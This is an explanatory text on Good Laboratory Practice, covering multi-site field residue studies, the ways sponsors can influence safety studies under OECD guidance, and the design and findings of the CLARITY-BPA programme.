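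Ten sites make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, but with the study director at the centre, nine lines of communication are enough. The OECD wants the director to deal with each investigator directly and to use an intermediary, such as an interpreter, only when unavoidable. It also advises sending test messages to check telephone numbers and email addresses, finding out whether rural field stations have a signal, and allowing for time zones. Rajashekhar adds that the sponsor should not interfere in communication between the director and an investigator, and that a site should not send its results only to the sponsor.

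The nine lines are for instructions, and the study needs other contacts as well. Samples have to get from eight fields to Belgium, and quality assurance staff each write to several people. The arrangement also makes the study director a bottleneck. When tomatoes ripen in Spain and Italy in the same week, every question goes to the director, and the OECD can recommend only that the director be "readily available".

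Staff should normally follow their own site's standard operating procedures, which they already know. If the director wants all eight crews to use the test facility's procedure for freezing tomatoes, the director has to state this in the plan, and the managers of each site have to accept it in writing. The test facility must then send out every revision and make sure that the crews stop using the old version. For the tomato study, the plan should probably fix whatever affects the residue, such as the dose and the timing of the harvest, and leave matters like freezer maintenance to local procedures.

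### Quality assurance at a distance

The test facility's management designates a lead quality assurance unit, usually its own, to oversee quality assurance for the whole study. Each site's managers are responsible for having their part of the study inspected. A large field station may have its own quality assurance staff, but where a site has none, as may be the case on a farm with a few test plots, the lead unit or a contractor can do the inspections. OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) recommends deciding before work begins at a site who will check the relevant part of the plan, who will inspect the fieldwork, and who will compare the raw data with what the investigator reports.

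The crew at a Spanish site shouldn't spray in strong wind, in rain or shortly before rain, so the spraying date may change at short notice. An inspector who wants to watch needs a flexible schedule, and the investigator has to tell them the new date in time. Afterwards the inspector reports in writing to the investigator, the site's managers, the study director, the test facility's managers and the lead unit, so a bad finding reaches Germany without having to pass through the Spanish managers. However, the site's inspectors don't have to send the director their reports on general facilities and routine processes unless they judge that the findings might compromise the phase. The director and the lead unit can ask about these inspections, and they probably should in a study that depends on freezers.

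All ten sites enter the study in their master schedules under the same identification, with the study director's name and the dates of the local phase. The nine test sites also list their principal investigators. A manager in Belgium can then see whether the study's sixteen bags of tomatoes will arrive in the same fortnight as another client's lettuces.

### Spraying, picking and shipping

Residue chemists look for very small amounts, so a trace of undiluted fungicide on a sample bag could ruin the result. Each site has to store the fungicide away from the samples. Crews should choose plots where spray is unlikely to drift in from neighbouring land, preferably plots with a documented history of pesticide use. The control plot is a check for contamination, because any fungicide on its tomatoes must have come from somewhere other than the planned spraying.

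A crew mixes the fungicide with water in the field just before spraying it. The OECD accepts that collecting and analysing a sample of this mixture at every residue trial is often impractical. The crew should instead record the volume of each component, the time of mixing and the time spraying ended. Staff should write in indelible ink. If they can't avoid pencil outdoors, they should make a verified copy as soon as they can and record why they used pencil. A seasonal worker who only pulls weeds under supervision needs no training record, but one who writes down the weight of the harvest does.

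Samples travel with chain-of-custody records of who held them, when, and in what condition. The study director has to make sure all the investigators understand the procedure. Before anything leaves a site, the people involved should have agreed who packs the box, who carries it, which customs papers it needs and how to keep the contents frozen. The treated and control tomatoes need separate, clearly labelled packaging, because juice leaking from a treated bag could put fungicide on the control.

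### One thawed box

On Monday the Greek crew packs its two bags in dry ice with a temperature logger, and the investigator signs a dispatch record that gives the temperature as −21 °C. The courier's van breaks down in Austria. When a technician in Belgium opens the box on Thursday, the dry ice is gone and the tomatoes are soft. The logger shows they were above freezing for 19 hours, although the study plan requires them to stay below −18 °C throughout.

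The technician describes the condition of the tomatoes in the laboratory's records, attaches the logger's printout, and signs and dates the entry. The Belgian investigator acknowledges the deviation and reports it to the study director, who contacts the Greek investigator. Neither investigator may throw away the soft tomatoes without the study director's written permission.

The director now has to judge how much the thaw has affected the sample. A pesticide can break down in warm, damaged fruit, so the thawed sample may contain less fungicide than the tomatoes did at harvest. The error would favour the sponsor, because a low residue makes the product look safer. The director might reasonably accept the sample if earlier experiments had shown that this fungicide survives two days in thawed tomatoes. There are none, so the director asks the Greek site to send its reserve bags, which arrive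 frozen. The plan already allows the reserve to be used, so it doesn't need amending. Without a reserve, the study would be down to seven usable trials, and the sponsor might have to wait until the next summer to repeat the eighth.

The Belgian investigator describes the thawed box in the laboratory's phase report, and the Greek investigator covers both shipments in the field report. Quality assurance staff at the two sites compare these reports with the raw data. In the final report, the study director then explains the deviation and the reasons for using the reserve, and the lead unit checks that the director has incorporated the investigators' contributions properly. A regulator can trace the Greek residue figure to the second box and find out what happened to the first.

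Other deviations are easier to handle. Suppose one of the Italian crews sprays 8% too much. Under the OECD test guideline, results are comparable when the dose differs from the label by up to 25% and nothing else deviates. The director acknowledges the deviation, records that its effect was negligible and keeps the result. If the crew had also picked the tomatoes a day early, the director could not have relied on this rule, because it allows only one such deviation at a time.

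### Who signs for what

| Signature | Document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Study director | Study plan and amendments | The whole study |
| Each principal investigator | Study plan, or another written agreement | Willingness to carry out the phase under the plan and GLP |
| Each principal investigator | Phase report or written assurance | The work at that site and how far it complied with GLP |
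| Quality assurance for each site | Quality assurance statement | Inspections at that site |
| Lead quality assurance | Statement in the final report | Inspections at the test facility, with those at the sites included or referenced |
| Study director | Final report | The validity of all the data and the extent of GLP compliance at all ten sites |

An investigator can send the study director the original data instead of writing a phase report, but still has to declare how far the work complied with GLP. The lead unit can attach the sites' quality assurance statements to the final report or combine their contents in its own statement. According to the OECD, an incomplete statement may lead a regulator to reject the study.

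The director's claim of compliance has to cover the remote sites and agree with what the investigators have declared. If the Portuguese investigator admits that nobody calibrated the balance, the director can't claim full compliance for the study. If somebody discovers an error in the French data a year later, the director and the French investigator have to agree the corrective action, and the director has to amend the final report.

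The final report also gives the location of the records and samples. Each investigator either sends them to the study director or archives them as the plan provides and tells the director when and where. Until then, the site needs secure temporary storage. A field station without an adequate archive has to transfer its material to one that meets GLP requirements, but its managers should still keep enough records to show that the site took part.

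### The field in Morocco

Morocco is outside the mutual acceptance system, and in this example no monitoring authority has ever inspected the field there. The test facility may still use the site, but its management has to document why. The reason might be that the sponsor plans to sell the fungicide to Moroccan growers. Management should also warn the site that inspectors from a country that receives the study might visit.

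The final report has to identify any site that did not comply with GLP. Cooper-Hannan and colleagues add that the report should address how the non-compliance could have affected the study. They also caution that quality assurance monitoring may not give formal GLP status to a site outside a national programme. The study director should make clear whether the Moroccan crew broke the rules or followed them without an authority to confirm it. Breaking the rules is a reason to doubt the data, while the lack of confirmation mainly affects whether regulators have to accept them.

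A regulator that refuses the Moroccan data still has seven trials and can decide whether they are enough. If the Belgian laboratory were outside the system instead, the regulator could refuse every residue figure in the study. The sponsor and the test facility therefore have good reason to choose the laboratory more carefully than any single field.

### What the study director cannot see

The OECD acknowledges that the director of a field study "will have to rely heavily" on the investigators and their staff. The director may sign the final report partly on the basis of their written assurances.

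Suppose an Italian crew picks its tomatoes three days late and the investigator writes down the planned date. The fungicide has had ten days to break down instead of seven, so the residue is probably lower than it would have been on the planned date. The site's quality assurance inspector watched the spraying but not the harvest. The Belgian laboratory measures the tomatoes correctly. The phase report matches the raw data because both contain the false date, and the study director signs the final report in good faith.

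The director might have caught this by telephoning on the day of the harvest, or by comparing the harvest record with the crew's time sheets and the freezer log. An unusually low figure compared with the other Italian site's might also have raised suspicion, although residues can differ between fields for legitimate reasons. After a crew has cleared a field, there is little left to examine except the crew's records. The laboratory's work is easier to check afterwards, since another chemist can go through the instrument's output and may be able to analyse what remains of the sample.

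Quality assurance gives the director a second source of information, but when a site has its own inspectors, they answer to the same managers as the investigator. This is good enough for catching honest mistakes, because a second person looks at the work. It is much weaker when the managers want to hide something. CCIC Huatongwei had a quality assurance unit, and photocopied data still got into its reports.

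The director's signature matters even though it covers work the director never saw. Without it, the sponsor would have signed accounts of nine pieces of work and nobody obliged to check that they fit together. The signature also gives the director a reason to ask awkward questions, since the director will have to answer for the Italian harvest whether or not anyone in Germany saw it. The best additional check is probably a visit from the lead quality assurance unit on the day of picking, because its staff work for a different company from the crew. But eight fields of tomatoes may ripen within a few weeks, and a small unit will have to choose which to visit.

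## How a sponsor can influence a study it pays for

The director of the fungicide study depended on field crews that nobody in Germany could watch. A study director also depends on the sponsor, which pays for the work, usually supplies the test item and often reads the report before the director signs it. In some studies the sponsor also employs some of the staff.

In May 2020 the OECD published a paper, No. 21 in its GLP series, on how sponsors might influence a study's conclusions, deliberately or not. GLP officials from ten countries drafted it and explained what a laboratory should do in 18 situations. They started from "a perception that sponsors may have influence" and gave no actual cases or estimate of how often sponsors interfere.

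The advice about what sponsors do is mainly for laboratories, which inspectors can visit. Test facility managers are supposed to protect the study from outside influence, even when it comes from the sponsor, who is their customer.

### A laboratory that wants to keep its customer

Suppose a manufacturer places ten studies a year with a contract laboratory that runs forty. If a study director there reaches an unwelcome conclusion, the manufacturer can take its next ten studies elsewhere without giving a reason. The OECD describes two ways this kind of relationship can harm a study. The sponsor may put pressure on the laboratory over how it conducts or reports the work, or the laboratory may be so keen to please the sponsor that it neglects GLP and data integrity without any request from the sponsor.

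The main safeguard is the correspondence that the laboratory should keep. A sponsor that knows inspectors may read its emails will probably be more careful about what it asks for, though it can make requests by telephone instead. Correspondence is much less useful when the laboratory is eager to please, because a study director may soften a sentence after guessing what the sponsor would like, without any request to record.

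### The sponsor's people inside the study

When a large manufacturer runs the study in its own laboratory, the sponsor's representative may also be the laboratory's manager. The OECD accepts this as long as the company defines each role clearly and records who decided what. The company may instead employ only the study director and pay outside laboratories to do all the experimental work. The director's office still counts as a test facility, is subject to GLP inspection, and should hold either the final reports on each phase or all the raw data, as originals or authenticated copies.

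In other studies a contract laboratory is in charge and the sponsor runs one of the test sites. Drug companies often measure the amount of a drug in the animals' blood themselves, because they have experience with the molecule. The principal investigator at that site is then an employee of the sponsor who takes instructions from a study director at another company. The OECD wants the investigator and the study director to document their communication, and it doesn't want the sponsor and the investigator to communicate directly about the study without including the study director. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, since the investigator may see the sponsor's representative every day. But under the OECD's multi-site guidance (2002), the study director may visit the sponsor's site and the lead quality assurance unit may inspect it. The director must also state in the final report how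 far the sponsor's own work complied with GLP.

The sponsor may also send people to the contract laboratory, for example when a test item has to be put into the animal by a surgical procedure that the laboratory's technicians have never done. In a viral clearance study, which tests how well a manufacturing process removes viruses from a product, the sponsor's staff may be needed to reproduce the process on a small scale. They count as study personnel and work under the laboratory's control. The laboratory's managers should approve their competence and keep records of their training, including in GLP. The study plan has to state that they came from the sponsor, and the final report has to describe what they did. They should report any departure they make from the plan directly to the study director.

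Letting the sponsor provide the quality assurance is harder to justify. Quality assurance staff are supposed to be independent of the study, but here they would be checking work on a product that their employer or client wants to sell. The OECD warns of a conflict of interest but does not forbid the arrangement. If the laboratory can't avoid it, perhaps because one phase needs a specialist inspector, the study plan has to justify it. The laboratory's managers must formally appoint the inspector, who reports to them and to the study director as usual. This lets the laboratory see the reported findings, but it doesn't prevent the inspector from leaving some out.

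### A second reading of the slides

Many animal studies depend on one pathologist, who examines thin slices of tissue under a microscope and decides, for example, whether a cluster of liver cells is a tumour or a harmless overgrowth. Because this requires judgement, laboratories often have a second pathologist reread some of the slides. GLP does not require this peer review, but most regulators expect it, according to the OECD's *Guidance on the GLP Requirements for Peer Review of Histopathology* (2014). The sponsor may insist on a particular reviewer, and No. 21 covers cases where the sponsor does the review itself.

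There are good reasons to allow this. A reviewer who has worked on the same chemical before can recognize its effects and name them consistently across studies. A second reader can also notice when the first has gradually begun to grade the same change as more or less severe. Lynda Lanning, an FDA pathologist, calls this "diagnostic drift" in the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast*.

A few changed diagnoses can change the result of a study. Suppose the study pathologist finds liver tumours in 7 of 50 rats on the highest dose and in 1 of 50 untreated rats. If the chemical had no effect and the eight tumours fell at random among the 100 rats, seven or more would land in the treated group only about 3% of the time. The sponsor's pathologist then argues that four of the seven are overgrowths, and the study pathologist agrees. That leaves three tumours against one, and chance alone would put at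 least three of four in the treated group about 31% of the time. The sponsor's pathologist may well be right about all four rats, but a review limited to slides with reported tumours could lower the tumour count and never raise it.

The study plan should explain how the laboratory will choose tissues for review, and whether the review will happen before or after the study pathologist signs the pathology report. The study file should record which tissues the reviewer examined and include all correspondence about them between the sponsor, the laboratory and the reviewer, including minutes of teleconferences. The reviewer's own notes on individual slides can normally be discarded. If the two pathologists disagree, the OECD wants them to follow a written, unbiased procedure, and an independent expert or panel may settle the matter. The final report gives the reviewer's name and affiliation, so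 a regulator can see whether the reviewer works for the sponsor.

How much else the regulator can see depends on when the review takes place. If it comes after the pathology report is signed, the changes have to appear in an amendment, and anyone can compare the old diagnoses with the new ones. If it comes before, the report may contain only the three agreed tumours and a statement that a review took place. The OECD said in a 2017 answer that laboratories must keep correspondence about differences that may affect the study's conclusions, but this correspondence goes into the study file, which a regulator's assessor does not normally read. The FDA's *Pathology Peer Review in Nonclinical Toxicology Studies* (2021) takes the same position, and treats changes made before signature as part of the ordinary process of reaching a diagnosis.

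The FDA suggests that the study pathologist write down his or her diagnoses and interpretations before the review begins, to preserve the first opinion. The laboratory can also use an audit trail, or lock the diagnoses in an electronic system before the reviewer sees the slides. Either method would let an inspector find the original seven tumours. These are only options in non-binding guidance, but locking the diagnoses seems cheap compared with a two-year rat study.

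Laboratories had been slow to agree on such matters. In *Scientific and Regulatory Policy Committee Review*, Fikes, Patrick and colleagues (2015) wrote a common interpretation of the OECD's guidance on behalf of toxicologic pathology societies around the world, so that companies would not each apply it differently. Six years later the FDA still found that record-keeping varied between laboratories. Lanning adds that the records were not always good enough to show that the study pathologist's findings were free of undue influence.

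### Control through the contract

A sponsor that stays out of the laboratory can still have considerable influence on a study through the contract. It can choose the test sites, although the study director is still responsible for them. The OECD wants the director included in all communication about the study between the sponsor and a site. Sometimes a sponsor says that one phase is too difficult for any GLP laboratory and wants to do it in its own non-GLP laboratory, even though suitable GLP laboratories may exist. Some monitoring authorities require their approval first. The final report must declare the non-compliance and assess its effect, as it would for any other non-compliant site.

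The sponsor also controls the test item. It could send the laboratory a purer batch than the one it means to sell, so the animals would never be exposed to an impurity that harms people. If the laboratory lacks full data on the item's composition, the OECD warns that the gap may be a critical deviation from GLP, depending on what is missing. Except in short-term studies, the laboratory must also keep a sample of each batch, so a chemist can later find out what the animals received. The OECD has confirmed that this requirement includes items that arrive ready to use.

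Sponsors commonly read the report in draft and may catch real mistakes, such as a wrong batch number. They can also use this review to influence the conclusions, as Monsanto did in 1975 when it got IBT to soften its conclusion about a PCB product. The OECD recommends that the laboratory keep the correspondence about the report, the draft versions, or both. It also strongly recommends that quality assurance staff audit the report after the study director has incorporated the sponsor's comments. An earlier audit would not cover the changes made in response to those comments.

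The UK monitoring authority's *GLPMA Guidance on Study Reporting* (2022) requires the quality assurance statement to be in place before the study director signs the statement of GLP compliance. An audit at this stage should catch a changed tumour count, because the auditor compares the report with the raw data. It might well miss a softened conclusion that the data could just about support, because quality assurance staff are not there to overrule a scientific interpretation. An inspector with both drafts could see that the wording had changed and ask the director why.

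A sponsor can also delay an unwelcome report by not commenting on it. Until the study director signs the final report, the records may stay outside the archive, where they are easier to lose or damage. The OECD strongly advises laboratories to set deadlines for comments in the study plan or the contract. If the sponsor has 30 days to comment, for example, and sends nothing, the study director issues the report on day 31. This may be the paper's most practical suggestion, because the sponsor can no longer hold up the report by doing nothing.

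The OECD's advice to sponsors encourages them to monitor the laboratories they hire, but an auditor sent by the sponsor during a study could also influence it. No. 21 therefore keeps the sponsor's audit separate from the laboratory's own quality assurance. The laboratory has to record any deviation in its own system, even if the auditor has already written it up.

### Stopping a study

Suppose a rat study has run for 14 of its 24 months, and tumours have begun to appear in the treated animals. The sponsor can tell the laboratory to stop. The sponsor may have an innocent reason, such as dropping the product or running out of money, but either way nobody will complete the study.

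GLP does not prevent a sponsor from ending a study early. The OECD requires a study plan amendment explaining why the study ended, and the laboratory should keep the sponsor's messages justifying the decision. The study stays on the master schedule, marked as terminated. Some monitoring authorities also expect a summary of the main findings up to that point, with a quality assurance audit.

The British authority, the UK GLPMA, is stricter. It requires a summary report whenever a terminated study has produced data, and the laboratory must archive the data and any samples. Quality assurance staff must verify the amendment that ends the study, but they need to audit the summary only if the laboratory still wants to claim GLP compliance. The laboratory doesn't have to write a summary if the director has signed the plan but there are no data yet.

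A sponsor can also ask the laboratory to continue a study but change it from GLP to non-GLP. A regulator that accepts only GLP studies might then never receive it. The laboratory must document the request in the same way and mark the change on the master schedule. An inspector who sees that one sponsor's studies are repeatedly stopped or lose their GLP status has a reason to open the files. But these rules only preserve evidence at the laboratory. They do not require the sponsor to send a terminated study to a regulator, though other laws may require a company to report signs of harm, whatever the study's status.

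### Early results and reopened reports

Some sponsors ask for results before the study is over. During a public health emergency, a regulator may want an interim report so that patients can get a drug sooner. At other times the sponsor may want to show promising early figures. The OECD's *Guidance Document for Receiving Authorities* (2019) warns that interim reports may leave out relevant information and may change before the study is complete. For example, rats that are healthy at six months may still develop tumours that normally appear in the second year.

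A laboratory may issue interim results as long as the study director does not claim that they comply with GLP. If a regulator requires the interim report, the OECD says it should comply with GLP. In Britain, the laboratory then also needs the regulator's request in writing, quality assurance staff must audit the report, and the report must list the remaining work.

After the study director has signed a report, the sponsor may want to add to it. Amendments are meant for correcting mistakes and omissions. If a sponsor could reopen a report whenever it liked, it could ask for one statistical analysis after another until the effect disappeared. The OECD therefore allows new data or a reanalysis only in exceptional circumstances, mainly when a regulator asks for it. Monitoring authorities usually refuse if the idea comes from the sponsor or the laboratory, although most consider each request individually.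 When they do allow it, the original data must stay in the report, and the amendment must give the reason for reopening the study. A British laboratory has to contact the monitoring authority before it reopens a study for more experiments.

A sponsor may also ask the laboratory to collect extra blood or tissue for the sponsor's own exploratory research. The study plan should schedule this sampling, and the study director should state in the final report that the sampling fell outside the GLP study and did not interfere with it. Some authorities also want to see the exploratory results. If the sponsor decides to use specimens from the study for such research only after the study is complete, and this could jeopardize GLP compliance, the OECD expects an amendment to the report.

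In a fuller answer in August 2026, the OECD said an amendment should contain the reason for the change and a statement from the study director on how far the changes comply with GLP, as well as the old and new passages and the quality assurance statement. A regulator's question can also lead to an amendment, for instance when the methods section lacks the detail an assessor needs to understand what the laboratory did.

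The laboratory then sends the amendment to the sponsor, which is supposed to pass it on to the regulator but could withhold bad news. The OECD's answer addresses this only where a regulator has asked for an audit of a study and the audit shows that the report needs amending. In that case somebody should tell the regulator, so that it can demand the amendment from the sponsor, but the OECD doesn't specify who. The answer provides no such direct route when the laboratory finds its own mistake. The UK GLPMA wants laboratories to get confirmation that the sponsor has received an amended report, but this doesn't establish that the regulator has it too. It also wants managers to find the cause of the error and check whether it affects other reports. SDWH in Suzhou could have done this when it found duplicated data in its reports.

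### One investigation, three studies

A sponsor can also divide an investigation into several studies, each with its own plan, director and final report. The example in No. 21 is a chronic toxicity study, in which animals receive a substance for a large part of their lives. One study covers the dosing and examination of the animals, a second measures the substance in their blood plasma, and a third uses those measurements to calculate how much the animals absorbed and how long it stayed in their bodies. In a multi-site study, all three would be phases under a single director.

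Suppose the first laboratory gives rats a drug and finds no harm at the highest dose. Its director signs the report in March. In June the plasma laboratory reports surprisingly little drug in the blood, and in July the third study shows that the rats absorbed only 2% of the dose. All three reports are accurate, but the finding of no harm is now much weaker evidence that the drug is safe, because the rats absorbed so little of it.

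In a multi-site study, one director would have seen all these results before signing and had to address them in the conclusion. Here the first director finished months earlier and was never responsible for the plasma. The other two have no reason to comment on the health of the rats. The first person to read all three reports together may well work for the sponsor, which also interprets the reports in its application.

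When the work is split into separate studies, a mistake in one may also go unreported to the other. If the first laboratory swaps the labels on the low-dose and high-dose blood tubes, the plasma laboratory's measurements will be accurate but attributed to the wrong doses. In a multi-site study, the person who discovers the swap tells the study director, who has to judge its effect on the whole study. In separate studies, the first laboratory records a deviation in its own file, and the plasma study's director may hear of it only if somebody thinks to pass it on.

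The OECD makes the sponsor responsible for the integrity of the package and requires it to submit the final reports unaltered. Each study must comply with GLP on its own, and its plan and report must clearly link it to the related studies. The laboratories must also document every transfer of material between them. These records would help a regulator who suspected that something was missing. If the sponsor had plasma sent to two laboratories and submitted only the result it preferred, the records of the laboratory that shipped the plasma should show both deliveries. Somebody would still have to ask for them, because they are unlikely to be in the package.

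Separate studies can also be awkward to document. Each study director has to define a test item and a test system and draw a conclusion, which is easy for a rat study but rather strange for a set of calculations. The OECD acknowledges the difficulty and does not forbid the practice, but it warns that some regulators may not accept a safety study divided in this way.

Responsibility for a package differs from responsibility for its science. The sponsor can fulfil its duty by submitting three complete, unaltered reports. Each study director is responsible for one of them, and nobody independent of the sponsor has to say whether the three together support the claim that the drug is safe. The regulator's assessors have to judge that themselves. They may be able to, but they have less help than a single final report would have given them.

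### What the sponsor still decides

No. 21 concludes that sponsors' influence on studies "is not sufficiently covered and clarified by the GLP principles and guidance". It explains what inspectors expect but does not change the Principles. It is still current. The documents that BfR lists after it deal with data integrity, quality assurance, quality improvement tools and computing, and none is specifically about sponsors.

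The sponsor still chooses the laboratory, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. A laboratory can keep every email, audit every draft and issue its report on time, and still lose the customer because of what the report concluded. The study file would contain no record of this, because it happens after the study ends.

The sponsor also decides, once it has the results, whether to apply for registration. It may abandon the product, which is often the right response to a bad result, or pay a second laboratory for a new study. GLP applies to each study separately, so both studies could comply fully. Whether the regulator sees the first one depends on other laws and on the sponsor.

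## A study divided between a government laboratory and universities

When a manufacturer pays for a safety study, people who distrust the result can blame the funding, and that argument held up research on bisphenol A (BPA) for years. Companies use BPA to make hard plastics and the resin linings of food cans, and some of it passes into food. Surveys in the early 2000s found it in the urine of almost all Americans, according to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, or NIEHS (2021). BPA binds to oestrogen receptors, so it may act like a hormone.

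In 2012 NIEHS and the FDA began the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA), a programme they hoped would bring the two sides together. It combined a GLP study at an FDA laboratory with university studies on rats from the same litters.

### The argument over who paid

The best-known figures come from vom Saal and Hughes's *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), which reviewed 115 animal studies published by the end of 2004. Ninety-four of them reported significant effects at low doses. Effect Measure (2005), a public health blog, quoted the breakdown by funder, in which 94 of 104 government-funded studies and none of the 11 industry-funded studies reported effects.

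Chance can't explain this. If funding had nothing to do with the results, the probability that all 11 industry studies would fall among the 21 negative ones would be about one in two billion. But the two groups of studies differed in more than funding. Industry mostly pays for GLP studies that follow official test guidelines, because regulators require them, while public money mostly pays for exploratory research. Hengstler and colleagues (2011), in *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards*, called it "naive" to ignore this, since exploratory studies have different goals and usually use few animals. An industry letter described in Scientific American's *Toxicology* criticized dozens of academic studies for using small samples, testing a single dose or stopping before any disease appeared.

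This is a good objection to the count, but it doesn't show that the industry studies were right. Small studies are more likely to produce false alarms, but standard studies can miss harm that their measurements don't cover. Vom Saal and Hughes also complained that researchers in some industry-funded studies had ignored the results of their positive controls (animals given a known oestrogen to check that the test can detect one), and that many negative studies had used a strain of rat unsuitable for studying oestrogens.

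The dispute then moved on to GLP. *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers et al., 2009) objected that regulators had declared BPA safe based mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. Tyl, who had directed the studies, defended them and GLP in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (vom Saal and Myers, 2010) answered that her prostate data were flawed and that the chemical industry had funded all her work on BPA. *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making* (McCarty et al., 2012) pointed out that publicly funded scientists have biases too. By then, a new study from either camp would probably have persuaded few people in the other.

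### One set of rats

NIEHS paid for both parts of the programme, funding the GLP study (the "core study") through an agreement with the FDA and the university work through grants. A panel convened by NIEHS judged the grant applications on scientific merit, and FDA scientists advised only on whether the projects were feasible. Heindel, Newbold and colleagues (2015), in *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*, count 13 university studies. The National Toxicology Program's *The Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on Bisphenol A Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA)* (2021) counts 14 university researchers, apparently because two of them shared a project on the brain.

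The participants were not neutral, even without industry money. The FDA had already judged BPA safe at current exposures, and vom Saal, one of the 14, had spent years arguing that it was not.

The core study took place at the FDA's National Center for Toxicological Research in Arkansas. Staff gave pregnant rats BPA through a tube from the sixth day of pregnancy and dosed the pups directly from the day after birth. The five daily doses were 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 and 25,000 micrograms (μg) per kilogram of body weight. The FDA estimated that people take in less than 1 μg per kilogram from food, and the EPA estimated a safe daily intake, or reference dose, of 50 μg. A control group received only the liquid used to carry the BPA. Two more groups received ethinyl estradiol, a synthetic oestrogen, as a positive control.

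Some rats received BPA for life. Others, in the stop-dose arm, received it only until weaning at 21 days, so any later harm would have to come from early exposure. For each sex, dose and arm, the staff assigned 46 to 50 rats to a two-year group and 20 to 26 to a one-year group. The ethinyl estradiol groups had 26 rats of each sex at each time point. The core study had no stop-dose group for ethinyl estradiol because the animal rooms were full.

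The universities received tissues from siblings of these rats, mostly taken at younger ages. FDA staff removed the organs according to each laboratory's written instructions and shipped them. University staff travelled to Arkansas for behaviour tests. Several laboratories often received different organs from the same rat, which reduced the number of animals needed and let researchers compare effects across the body.

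Only the core study was under GLP. The FDA centre's quality assurance unit inspected it and audited the data and a draft of the report. The universities' rats had the same housing and doses as those in the core study, but the universities' measurements were outside GLP. Unlike test sites, the university laboratories did not answer to a study director. Each group chose its own measurements, time points and sample sizes, and was responsible for analysing and reporting its own data.

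The university group studying the testes had asked for extra rats on 250,000 μg, and some of these shared rooms with other rats in the programme, which created a risk of contamination. After the experiment had begun, researchers discovered that control rats in an earlier study had as much of a BPA breakdown product in their blood as rats on 2.5 μg, probably because heavily dosed neighbours had contaminated them. In CLARITY-BPA, Heindel and colleagues found the same product in eight of ten control females that had shared a room with the 250,000 μg group. About 20% of the core study's rats had spent a short time in such rooms. The core team repeated every analysis without them, because controls that have absorbed BPA could hide an effect at the lowest dose.

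### Raw data before the codes

The university laboratories received coded samples and did not know which rats had been given BPA. Each laboratory had to send its coded raw data to an NIEHS database and explain anything missing. The database's administrator compared the data with the FDA's list of samples and locked the data in a read-only archive. The administrator matched the codes to the doses only after every laboratory that shared the same animals had deposited its data. A team from the FDA, NIEHS and the universities had to approve each step.

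In two partial exceptions, a group learned early which coded samples were controls, BPA or ethinyl estradiol, because it needed preliminary statistics to plan further experiments. The group first had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

Having scientists hand over their raw data before they learn which animals got the chemical is a strong safeguard that GLP doesn't require. The administrator would have asked about a missing reading like the ones SDWH left out. However, the codes did not restrict how each group analysed its numbers, and Heindel and colleagues describe no requirement to fix the statistical methods in advance.

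### What the laboratories found

The National Toxicology Program's *The CLARITY-BPA Core Study* (2018) reported few effects of BPA. BPA may have caused the changes seen in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland at 25,000 μg. The higher dose of ethinyl estradiol had clear effects in females, including more mammary tumours, so these rats could respond to an oestrogen.

Among females given the lowest dose of BPA, 2.5 μg, only until weaning, 22% developed malignant mammary tumours, compared with 6% of the controls (p = 0.016). The core study report questioned whether BPA was the cause, because the increase did not appear at higher doses or in the rats dosed for life, and the stop-dose rats had no related non-cancerous changes in the mammary gland.

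The statistics give some support to their doubt. There were ten such comparisons for mammary tumours at two years, one for each of five doses in each of two arms. If BPA did nothing and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.016 about 15% of the time. They weren't quite independent, because the groups in each arm shared controls. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation, but a tumour rate more than three times that of the controls is hard to dismiss. A stop-dose ethinyl estradiol group could have shown whether brief early exposure to a known oestrogen causes these tumours in this strain.

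The university laboratories' published results were mixed:

| Subject and laboratory | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Prostate (Prins) | No cancer from BPA alone, but greater susceptibility to cancer after later oestrogen treatment, most of all at 2.5 μg |
| Mammary gland (Soto) | Changes in structure, larger at low doses, with a break between 25 and 250 μg |
| Ovary (Flaws) | Fewer follicles at 2.5 and 250 μg in 21-day-old rats |
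| Heart (Belcher) | More frequent and severe heart muscle disease in 21-day-old females |
| Urethra (vom Saal and Ricke) | A smaller urethra in newborn males at low doses |
| Uterus (Ho) | No significant effect on any single measure, but changes at 25 and 250 μg in a combined analysis |
| Brain (Patisaul, Rosenfeld) | Altered gene activity, no effect on anxiety, some evidence of poorer spatial learning in females at 2,500 μg |
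| Immune system (Kaminski) | Changes unlikely to weaken immunity in adults |
| Testis (Boekelheide) | Little or no effect from 2.5 to 25,000 μg |
| Thyroid (Zoeller) | No effect of BPA, but a drug known to suppress the thyroid also had little effect on the brain |

Kaminski's group made 1,160 measurements in BPA-treated rats, and 45 differed significantly from the controls. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 58 significant differences. Three other laboratories, which studied penile function, obesity and metabolism, had published no results by 2021, but their data are in the public database.

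So the university scientists did not all side against the FDA, even though many of them reported harm. NIEHS paid for all the work, so industry funding cannot explain why some of them disagreed with the core study. This doesn't show that the industry studies vom Saal and Hughes counted were unbiased, but it does show that scientists can disagree about BPA without funding from a manufacturer.

### Two ways to read a low-dose effect

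Much of the disagreement was about what an effect of BPA should look like. Toxicologists usually expect more of a poison to do more harm. The core study team therefore treated an effect at 2.5 μg that disappeared at 25 μg as probable noise. In a 2019 paper, they concluded that their data "do not suggest a plausible hazard" at the lower doses.

Several of the university groups thought that BPA, like some hormones, could have larger effects at low doses than at high ones. If so, the absence of tumours at higher doses is no reason to dismiss those at 2.5 μg. Soto's group considered the tumour result consistent with its own findings, which also showed the largest changes at low doses.

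Similar patterns in several organs would be better evidence than one unexpected tumour count, but the patterns here match only loosely. Soto's group found a break between 25 and 250 μg, Ho's found that those two doses had similar effects on the uterus, and Flaws's reported fewer follicles at 2.5 and 250 μg. The organs also often came from the same rats, so an unusual group of controls could have produced apparent effects in several laboratories. A new experiment, with the expected doses and effects specified in advance, would be a much better test.

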